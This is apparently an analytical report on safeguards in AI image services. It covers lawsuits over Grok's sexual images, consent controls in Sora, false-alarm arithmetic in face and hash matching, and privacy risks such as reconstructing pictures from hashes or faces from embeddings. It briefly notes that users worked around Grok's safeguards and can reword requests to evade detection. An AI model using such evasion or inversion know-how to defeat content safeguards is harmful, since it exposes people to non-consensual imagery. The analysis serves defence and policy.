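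Oregon alleges in its complaint that Grok lacked several standard protections, including adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, testing before release and independent evaluation. The state also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Weak safeguards could explain the rise, but so could better detection.

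The company denies that it tolerates such pictures. In a statement that Silverman quotes, it says that users deliberately broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and that it acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It also says that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok makes a picture and check every output.

The statement condemns explicit pictures of real people "made without their consent", but the protections it describes are broader. They are designed to refuse any request for explicit pictures of real people, which is necessary if the service cannot verify consent.

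The states allege that Grok can still make such pictures, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The courts have not yet ruled on this. Popular AI adds that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before filing, which suggests the safeguards work some of the time.

### Consent by enrolment in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora, unavailable since 26 April 2026, let people give consent by enrolling their own likeness through a feature called cameo. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version was meant to block videos of real people who had not opted in this way. It also restricted uploads of pictures of realistic-looking people.

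OpenAI later renamed the feature characters. A character covered a person's voice as well as their appearance, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes what that person controlled:

- They decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time.
- They could see every video that included it, even other users' drafts, and could delete or report any of them.
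- They could turn on stricter limits, for instance on major changes to their appearance or on embarrassing situations.

With a character, the user chooses an enrolled person, so the service can check whether that person has given permission without having to infer from a similarity score whom the video depicts. But if the singer's lookalike enrolled, her consent would be genuine, and viewers could still mistake her for the singer.

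Access to drafts is useful because a person who consents to one video may not consent to others. A man might let a friend use his character for a birthday joke and then find a fake video of himself confessing to a crime. He could delete it only after Sora had made it, and any copies already saved elsewhere would remain.

People who had not enrolled depended on Sora to recognise them as real and refuse to depict them. xAI's pledge required the same judgement. The system card does not report how often Sora did so. In a test of sexual content that used someone's likeness, Sora's safeguards scored 98.4 percent for blocking unsafe videos and 97.6 percent for allowing harmless ones. For sexual content without a likeness, the scores were 96.0 and 96.2 percent. These scores do not measure whether the people shown had consented.

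By March 2026, OpenAI also allowed users to make videos from photographs of friends and family. Users had to attest that they had consent from the people shown and the right to upload the picture. OpenAI's description does not mention any step in which those people confirmed their consent. The attestation gives the company grounds to punish a user who lied, but it is weak evidence that the user's claims are true.

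OpenAI partly made up for this with limits on content. It applied stricter rules to videos made from these uploads than to videos with characters, and even stricter rules when the picture showed a child or someone who looked young. If a student had uploaded a classmate's photograph and falsely attested to her consent, OpenAI would have had to rely on those rules to stop him from making a sexual video of her.

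## What small error rates do at large scale

A check that wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand will make thousands of errors a day at an image service that checks millions of harmless pictures daily. The service may also compare each face with thousands of enrolled people and repeat the checks after every edit, and each of these multiplies the opportunities for error. The next three calculations illustrate this with invented numbers.

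### When harmful pictures are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million images a day, and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule. Its safeguard detects 90 percent of the images that break the rule and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Break the rule | Follow the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| All images | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

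Only about 8 percent of the images the safeguard flags are harmful. Harmless images outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them can produce more false alarms than there are harmful images.

If π is the share of images that break the rule, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With the same safeguard, 90 percent of alarms would be correct if 1 image in 100 broke the rule, and 99.9 percent would be correct if half of them did. Half the images in EditSafetyBench are unsafe, so a safeguard could score very well there and still produce mostly false alarms in use. The 80 percent precision that OpenAI reported for its classifier of children's photographs applies only to a mix of images similar to the one in its test.

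The invented false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is not especially high. In the EditSafetyBench study, GPT wrongly refused 0.7 percent of edits to everyday photographs, seven times that rate. The volume isn't extreme either, since OpenAI's 4 billion images a week come to about 570 million a day.

Whether an operator can accept mostly false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. Under rules that the UK regulator Ofcom completed in November 2026, large platforms would have to look for CSAM in public posts, including material nobody has seen before. All platforms that host users' content would also have to permanently ban adults found sharing CSAM. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. A platform that banned people based on alarms like those in the table would mostly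 ban innocent users.

### When the gallery grows

Now suppose that a service compares each uploaded face with a gallery of N enrolled people, and that each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

At a false match rate of one in a million, a common setting in face recognition tests, a search against 100,000 enrolled people has about a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one false match. With a million enrolled people, the chance is 63 percent. To reduce it to 0.1 percent with 100,000 people enrolled, the service would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

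The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of error and that errors are unrelated, but neither is true of real faces. Someone with a distinctive face may have a false match rate of one in ten million, while someone who resembles many enrolled people has a rate of one in 100,000. In the gallery of 100,000, the first person has a 1 percent chance of a false match and the second a 63 percent chance. The errors also recur. If a woman's selfie falsely matches an enrolled singer, her next selfie probably will too, so the service may block her repeatedly while never blocking most other users.

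Search accuracy depends on who is in the gallery as well as on its size. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

### When a check runs after every edit

If errors are independent, a check with a 1 percent false alarm rate per picture will interrupt about 9.6 percent of harmless ten-step sessions, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.096.

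Pictures in an edit chain have a lot in common, so the check may repeat the same error. If it mistakes a red scarf for blood and the scarf stays in every picture, it may raise ten false alarms in one ten-picture session and none in the next 99, interrupting only 1 percent of sessions. As long as the error rate for each picture stays at 1 percent, the share of sessions interrupted cannot exceed 10 percent, however the errors are related.

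The false alarm rate may rise during a session, because a check that compares each face with the original is likely to make more mistakes as the face drifts. If the rate rose by one percentage point at every step, from 1 percent to 10 percent, the check would interrupt about 43 percent of ten-step sessions, assuming the errors are independent.

### Lookalikes and photo lineups

Argueta and colleagues tested how gallery size affects people who judge a match. When police search a gallery for a face from surveillance video, they may put the best match in a photo lineup and show it to a witness. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the best match is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

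The researchers used the recognition network ArcFace to search police booking photographs of Black men for eight "culprits", in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They removed each culprit's own photographs and took from each gallery the stranger whose face ArcFace matched most closely. They put that stranger in a lineup with five other men, who were the same for all three gallery sizes.

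The 104 participants, students at the University of Notre Dame, first learned a culprit's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a break, they viewed the six lineup photographs one at a time. The correct answer for these lineups was to choose nobody.

| Gallery | Stranger's average similarity to the culprit | Chose the stranger | Chose another man | Chose nobody |
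|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.249 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 0.406 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, the stranger received about a third of all selections, twice his expected share if people had picked at random from the six photographs. With the smaller galleries, he received about a fifth, close to a random share.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence in a selection was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest, and the difference between the smallest and the largest was not statistically significant. These averages also include people who chose one of the other five men.

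The experiment is small, and the galleries differed in more than size. The largest gallery came from a later version of the photograph collection, and the researchers tested it in a second phase with two new culprits. But earlier studies that Argueta and colleagues review found the same mechanism in software. As a gallery grows, the highest scores among strangers rise, while the scores of true matches stay about the same.

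This is a particular problem for recognising generated portraits. For three of the seven generators that Xiong and colleagues tested, the average ArcFace similarity to the real person was at most 0.35. In a separate study, the average similarity to the closest stranger among 24,000 booking photographs was 0.41. The comparison is rough because the studies used different photographs, but it suggests that a threshold low enough to catch weak likenesses would also match many strangers in a large gallery.

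### Telling whether the person is enrolled at all

Systems usually require a minimum score so that they can reject the best match when the person is not enrolled. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, instead use the best-matching person's other enrolled photographs to decide whether to reject it.

Suppose the top result of a search for a man's face is a photograph of someone called Tom. If the man is Tom, Tom's other photographs should also rank near the top. If he is a stranger, that photograph may have come first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting, and Tom's other photographs will probably rank much lower.

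The researchers trained a small neural network to make this judgement from the ranks of three additional photographs. They created examples by running each search twice, once with the person's own photographs in the gallery and once without. On booking photographs of Black men, the method was right 97.74 percent of the time, compared with 71.35 percent for a score threshold. When they shrank the search picture to 28 by 28 pixels, which widened the quality gap between it and the gallery photographs, the method was still right 93.29 percent of the time.

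Those results depend on a modern recognition network. With the older FaceNet, accuracy on the shrunken pictures fell to 50 to 54 percent, which is close to chance.

Half the searches in the comparison were for people enrolled in the gallery. The researchers had set the threshold to allow only one false match in 10,000 searches. If it kept to that rate, nearly all its errors were misses, and it missed more than half of the enrolled people. The new method's score of 97.74 percent reflects both kinds of error. If both were equally common, the method would wrongly match about 2.3 percent of people who were not enrolled. In 10 million searches for such people, it would make about 226,000 false matches, compared with 1,000 for the threshold. An image service whose users are mostly not enrolled might therefore do better with the threshold, even though it scored lower.

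The method also needs four enrolled photographs per person to achieve the results above. A service could take several frames from one video selfie, but these would share lighting and hairstyle, so they might all rank highly for the same lookalike. Bhatta and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for each demographic group and level of picture quality, so a service would have to determine both before choosing a classifier.

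### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. In the first example, suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent but lowers detection from 90 to 70 percent. The service then gets about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 9,999, and 41 percent of its alarms are correct, but it misses 300 harmful images instead of 100.

A second check can make alarms more reliable if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the service sends all 10,899 flagged images to another check that confirms 90 percent of the harmful ones and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 89 percent are right, though the service now misses 190 harmful images in total. If the second check instead confirms half of the false alarms, perhaps because both checks classify stage blood as real blood, about 5,000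 false alarms remain and only 14 percent of the alarms are right.

The lineup experiment shows that a second check may not be independent of the first. The software chooses a suspect because he resembles the culprit, and the witness then judges the same resemblance. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against him. An image service could similarly require another kind of evidence, such as whether the picture breaks a content rule, as Meta's system for scam adverts already does.

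Human review is another possible second check. If each alarm takes a minute, reviewing 10,899 alarms a day would take about 182 hours, or 23 people on eight-hour shifts. At OpenAI's volume, the same rates would require about 1,300 people. An editing service would also have to make users wait for the review or show them the picture before it.

Professional face examiners make mistakes too. In one study that Argueta and colleagues review, examiners compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport pictures from a gallery of more than a million, and were correct about 70 percent of the time. Another found that more accurate software made the examiners' task harder, because the wrong candidates it returned were more convincing. A third found that longer lists of candidates led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches.

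Face searches can return long lists of candidates in practice. Before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, software searched about 49 million images and gave the state police a list of 243 candidates, from which the examiner chose the ninth.

A changed hairstyle can also mislead reviewers. Participants in the lineup experiment sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man because his hair was different, though the researchers only observed this informally. Changing someone's hair is one of the most common uses of an image editor.

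### Why test results may not carry over

These calculations assume the error rates are known. In practice a service has to estimate them from tests, and a small test gives little information about rare errors. For example, a safeguard that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of harmless pictures has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a test of 1,000, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. On 10 million harmless pictures, the same safeguard would raise about 30,000 false alarms.

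Companies can collect more harmless pictures, but measuring how much abuse material a safeguard misses is harder because researchers cannot lawfully or ethically handle much of it. They use proxies, such as adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children in place of CSAM, and pictures of consenting adults in place of NCII.

A safeguard might recognise nudity and estimate age well in separate tests but fail when it must do both for the same picture. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* raises a similar concern about tools for finding image models that offenders have specialised to make abuse material. Results from tests on proxy material may not hold for real material, because a model may represent the two differently and offenders may customise models in ways the tests do not imitate. The paper calls for research into which proxies give valid results, and for authorised organisations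 to repeat the tests on real material.

Ordinary test sets also leave out people who are trying to avoid a match. Even the blurred and shrunken pictures in Bhatta and colleagues' tests only imitate poor cameras. A user whose request fails can change the picture or the wording and try again, so the detection rate can be much lower among determined users than in the test. The false alarm rate for everyone else stays the same.

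### The UK testing defence

In the UK, even a company testing its own model could commit an offence by accidentally producing criminal imagery, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The UK government acknowledges in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

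Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to solve this by giving authorised testers a "technology testing defence" for tests involving CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography. The UK government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that it could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says the defence could also let approved organisations possess image generators specialised for CSAM, which the same Act makes illegal.

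The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. They must first make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. As of November 2026 the defence was not yet operational, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, and the United States had no equivalent.

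Even when the defence is available, it may not cover every test a safeguard needs. The government's memorandum defines permitted testing as investigating whether a technology can create prohibited material or help to create it, or whether someone has made or adapted the technology for that purpose. Trying to produce prohibited images with an image service while its safeguards are running would fit that definition. Measuring how many existing abuse images a separate classifier misses fits less clearly, because the classifier does not create anything.

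## What matching costs in privacy

A safeguard that looks for known pictures or people has to keep a record to compare new pictures with. Whoever holds that record can lose it or use it for another purpose. The potential harm depends on whether the record is a hash, a face template, an edit history or a list of people who have asked for protection.

### Hashes of known pictures

Child-protection organisations share their hash lists with the companies that check uploads, so copies of each list exist in many places. Anyone who obtained a list could hash a picture they already had and learn whether it was listed. With a service such as Take It Down, a match would show that somebody had reported the picture. Worse, someone might be able to recover a picture from its hash.

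Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021) tested Microsoft's statement that nobody can recreate an image from a PhotoDNA hash, and produced thumbnail-quality pictures, with rough body shapes and faces, from the hashes alone. Some of the published examples were chosen for their quality, and not all the results were as good.

In 2024, Madden and colleagues concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all protect privacy well enough. They could not reconstruct varied photographs from the codes these systems produce. They had some success with celebrity portraits and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA, which has the longest code, and the rebuilt faces were too vague to recognise. Portraits have similar layouts, so a neural network can produce a plausible one by drawing a typical face.

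Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They produced approximate portraits from all three hashes, often with the right hair length and face shape, and argued that services should treat a hash almost as carefully as the picture.

Their measurements are less alarming than their conclusion. When they used PDQ to compare the rebuilt portraits with the originals, an average of 61 percent of bits matched for portraits rebuilt from PhotoDNA codes, 55 percent for PDQ and 53 percent for NeuralHash. Two unrelated pictures also match on about half their bits, so a score of 50 percent does not mean that half of the picture's features were recovered, as they interpret it. Other measures gave higher scores, up to 87 percent for PhotoDNA, but they do not show how unrelated portraits would score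 on those measures.

All three studies found that a PhotoDNA hash can reveal the rough appearance of some pictures, but none showed that a stranger could identify the person shown. A better image generator could make the reconstructions sharper, but it would have to invent most of the detail, because a PDQ hash contains only 256 bits. Even a rough reconstruction of an intimate picture could distress the person in it, especially if the leak also included their name.

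### Apple's plan to check photographs on the phone

Hash-matching software would find a banned cartoon as readily as an abuse image if the cartoon were on its list. This was a central objection to a plan Apple announced in August 2021.

Companies traditionally checked pictures on their own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because they cannot read the files they store or carry. Apple proposed having the phone compute a NeuralHash code for each photograph being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare the code with an encrypted list of known CSAM. Apple would learn about matches only after an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then review those pictures before Apple reported the account to NCMEC, the US centre that receives such reports.

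Under this design, Apple would have seen far less than if its servers could read every photograph. But customers could not inspect the encrypted list, and according to Hawkes and colleagues, critics feared that hackers or governments could get other pictures added to it. Researchers later showed that such scanning software could also hide a face recognition function. Apple said it would refuse government demands to expand the list, but critics doubted that it could keep that promise in every country.

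Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, it said it could not have built the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

The withdrawal also harmed children. A service that cannot read its users' files cannot find known abuse pictures among them, and each new copy violates the child's privacy again. The critics mainly objected to what the system might become, but the pictures it would have looked for already existed.

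The UK's Online Safety Act still contains a power to require scanning of encrypted messages, although the government has conceded that this is not yet technically feasible. Ofcom left scanning on users' devices out of the rules it completed in November 2026.

Most commercial image editors run on a company's servers. The company already receives each upload, so checking it against a hash list gives no new access to private photographs. But the objection that the list could be widened still applies, because users of an image editor cannot inspect the list either.

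### Face templates

A face template is the embedding that a service stores for an enrolled person. The platform that runs the matching, or a supplier, usually holds it. Someone with a stolen template and a compatible recognition network could search for that person in any collection of photographs, such as pictures of a demonstration, and the person couldn't change their face the way they would change a leaked password.

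A template can also reveal what the person looks like. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) rebuilt faces from the embeddings of 1,000 celebrity portraits and tested them on four other recognition networks. On average, those networks accepted 68 to 84 percent of the faces rebuilt with the best method as matches, depending on which system had produced the embeddings.

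Four of the six systems that produced embeddings were designed to protect privacy, but for three of those four, more than 83 percent of the rebuilt faces passed. Such designs mostly disguise the photograph and leave the embedding unprotected. However, the test used thresholds that would also accept 1 in 100 pairs of different people. Fewer rebuilt faces would have passed at the false match rate of one in a million that NIST uses.

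General image embeddings reveal much less about a person's identity than face recognition embeddings do. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested faces rebuilt from both kinds. Between 67 and 100 percent of those rebuilt from face recognition embeddings passed as the right person, depending on the method, while the rate for CLIP, DINOv2 and similar networks was close to zero. The threshold for a match was also loose, at a cosine similarity of only about 0.11.

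The researchers also trained a simple extra layer to extract identity from each kind of embedding. The table shows how many pairs of celebrity photographs it correctly matched, at a threshold meant to accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. The last column shows the effect of a method for removing identity from embeddings.

| Network | Same-person pairs matched | After removing identity |
|---|---|---|
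| ArcFace | 94.0% | – |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% |

The method averages each person's embeddings and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. If the columns of a matrix U are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, an embedding z becomes

(I − UUᵀ)z,

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of z that lies along those directions, and the software then rescales the result to length 1.

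CLIP's remaining match rate of 13 percent is far above the 0.01 percent expected by chance, although George and colleagues describe the remaining matches as near chance. DINOv2 and CLIP kept at least 98 percent of their accuracy at recognising objects. An embedding treated this way could help a safeguard find copies of a picture while storing less about who is in it. The safeguard could not use it to protect people by recognising their faces, because the method removes the information needed to do so.

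### Edit histories

A service that checks a whole editing session keeps the earlier pictures and instructions, which can reveal more than the finished picture because people often edit photographs to remove something. If a woman edits out a scar and then crops out a former partner, the history still shows both. It may also include versions she rejected and requests the service refused. The company could use this material to train models, and the police or the other side in a lawsuit could demand it.

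Deleting the history early limits these risks, but it also limits what a safeguard can do. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) write in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* that image generators such as DALL-E must delete user data within 30 days unless they remove identifying details or need the data for legal or security reasons. If a service deleted everything on that schedule, a woman who discovered a fake picture of herself after three months could not use its records to find out who had made it. China's rules, by contrast, require companies offering AI generation or editing to store logs, according to Young and colleagues.

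A service could instead delete the pictures and keep only their hashes, but Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked hash of a generated picture might let someone reconstruct part of the prompt, which can contain personal details.

A signed provenance record creates a different problem because it is attached to the file, where anyone who receives the picture can read it. Young and colleagues recommend that social media platforms let users download the full record. If a teacher blurs the pupils' faces before posting a class photograph, and the record includes a small copy of the original, that copy could reveal the faces. Omitting the copy would protect the pupils, but a safeguard could not then use the record to check who was in the original photograph.

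### Registries of people who ask for protection

A list of people who have asked for protection is sensitive even if it contains no pictures. Someone's presence on it may suggest that an intimate picture of her exists, or that she is afraid of a particular person. If enrolment requires an identity document, as YouTube's does, a leak could also give a stalker her legal name.

Take It Down avoids much of this risk because the picture never leaves the user's device. In 2023 it received more than 48,000 reports covering 89,000 hashes. The University of Surrey points out that a single report can ideally keep a picture off several large platforms before anyone posts it, which takes power away from a blackmailer.

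The need for matching is serious. Reports to NCMEC of online enticement, which includes sexual blackmail, rose by more than 300 percent between 2021 and 2023. In early 2023, the FBI and agencies in four other countries linked such blackmail to more than a dozen suicides.

Hawkes and colleagues object that Take It Down told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. They wrote to NCMEC twice in late 2023 and had received no reply when they published. They suggest that people report only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to think soon will be.

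A teenager who is being blackmailed would meet that condition. For people with a vaguer worry, the advice seems too cautious, because Take It Down uses PDQ, and there is only weak evidence that a PDQ hash reveals much about a picture.

An image editor's refusals can also reveal who is on a registry. If the editor accepts most people's photographs but refuses to edit one woman's, her colleague can infer that she has enrolled. A content rule that covers everyone, such as refusing to undress any real person, avoids this because a refusal doesn't indicate whether the person in the photograph has enrolled.

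### Protecting one face means examining many

If a teacher enrols her face so that an image service can refuse to make fakes of her, the service has to compute a template for every face its users upload and compare it with hers. It cannot skip other people's faces, because only the comparison can show that they are not hers. Almost none of the people whose biometric data it processes have asked for protection, and some, such as passers-by in the background, do not use the service.

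To limit the privacy risk, a service could compare faces only within a session and discard the templates when it ends. But it would still process the face of whoever is in the upload, and it would not recognise the teacher as someone who had asked for protection.

Enrolment by consent answers the objection for the teacher, but not for the people whose faces the service compares with hers. The service can protect them better by deleting their templates after each comparison, as Meta says it does with faces in suspicious adverts, so that a later leak would reveal nothing about them. However, it still has to scan their faces, and outsiders cannot easily check that it deletes the templates.

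If the face matcher ran only on pictures that another check had flagged, as Meta does with adverts, it would not scan the faces of people in most holiday photographs.

### Two biometric privacy laws

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of someone is ordinary personal data. A template computed to identify that person falls under Article 9, which prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law.

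The teacher can consent for herself, but a user who uploads a group photograph cannot consent for the other people in it, so the service would need a different exception for them. It could argue that a comparison within one session is not meant to identify anyone, but that argument might fail because the GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that confirm who someone is.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects scans of their face geometry. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

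Facebook's former Tag Suggestions feature shows how the Act can apply to people who never enrolled. The feature computed a "face signature" for each face in an uploaded photograph and compared it with stored templates of Facebook users. In 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois. Clayton Zellmer, who had never had a Facebook account, sued separately over photographs of him that friends had uploaded.

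In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against Zellmer, holding that the Act did not cover the face signatures of non-users because those signatures could not identify anyone. Facebook did not keep the signatures after the comparison, so the decision offers some support for services that delete templates immediately.

But the court also relied on evidence that nobody could recover information about a person from their face signature. The reconstructions by Han and colleagues show that this is not true of every face embedding, so the decision could be less helpful to another company.

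Laws like these also discourage companies from using face recognition at all. George and colleagues at the identity-verification company Persona write that many organisations cannot use it because of privacy law or their own policies. This creates demand for general image embeddings, which can still find reused backgrounds and copied pictures.

### Encrypted matching

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A service can use it to compare a new face with a gallery it cannot read.

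*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two servers. The first stores the encrypted gallery and receives the template of the new face. It computes an encrypted similarity score for every enrolled person and sends the scores to the second server, which has the decryption key. The second server decrypts the scores and, if the highest passes the threshold, reports to the first server which entry matched.

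Multiplying encrypted numbers is slow, so IDFace replaces the numbers furthest from 0 in each template with 1 or −1 and sets the rest to 0. For example, (0.7, −0.1, 0.1, −0.7) becomes (1, 0, 0, −1). The first server can then compute a score by adding and subtracting encrypted values. The simplification reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on standard tests.

Singhi and colleagues encrypt 96-bit perceptual hashes of generated pictures. To check whether a picture is in the registry, a user encrypts its hash before sending it. Without decrypting the hashes, the server counts the bits that differ between the user's hash and each entry, then combines the results into a single encrypted answer. Several organisations must cooperate to decrypt that answer.

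| | IDFace | Encrypted hash registry |
|---|---|---|
| What is encrypted | The enrolled templates | The stored hashes and the query |
| Time for one search | 0.126 seconds for 1 million templates | Over 100 seconds for 1,000 hashes |
| What the answer reveals | Who matched, if anyone | Whether anything matched |
| What remains exposed | The new face's template to one server, all the scores to the other | Everything, if enough key holders cooperate to decrypt it |

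IDFace's fastest search took about twice as long as an unencrypted one, a delay that a commercial service could probably accept. More accurate settings took up to 12 times as long. The hash registry is far slower. The researchers measured 137 milliseconds per comparison on a 56-processor server, so searching a million hashes would take about 38 hours. They suggest spreading the work over many machines, none of which could decrypt the data.

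IDFace protects enrolled people if someone steals the gallery, but the first server still receives an unencrypted template of every new face, including those of people who never asked for protection. The two servers could also decrypt the gallery together, so the protection is weaker if one company controls both.

Hawkes and colleagues propose a related kind of encryption for Take It Down. A platform would learn only which of its own pictures match a report, and the hashes of reported pictures that nobody had posted would stay secret. In 2024, however, they knew of no existing protocol suited to a third-party service that compares a few reported hashes with billions of pictures.

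Encryption does not stop an operator from adding the wrong pictures or people to a list, and it makes the list harder for outsiders to inspect, as Apple's critics pointed out. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) found in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that repeated match or no-match answers can reveal a template even if the service stores it encrypted. Their study assumes much more direct access to the matcher than an image editor normally gives its users, but it is still a good reason to limit how many searches one account can make.
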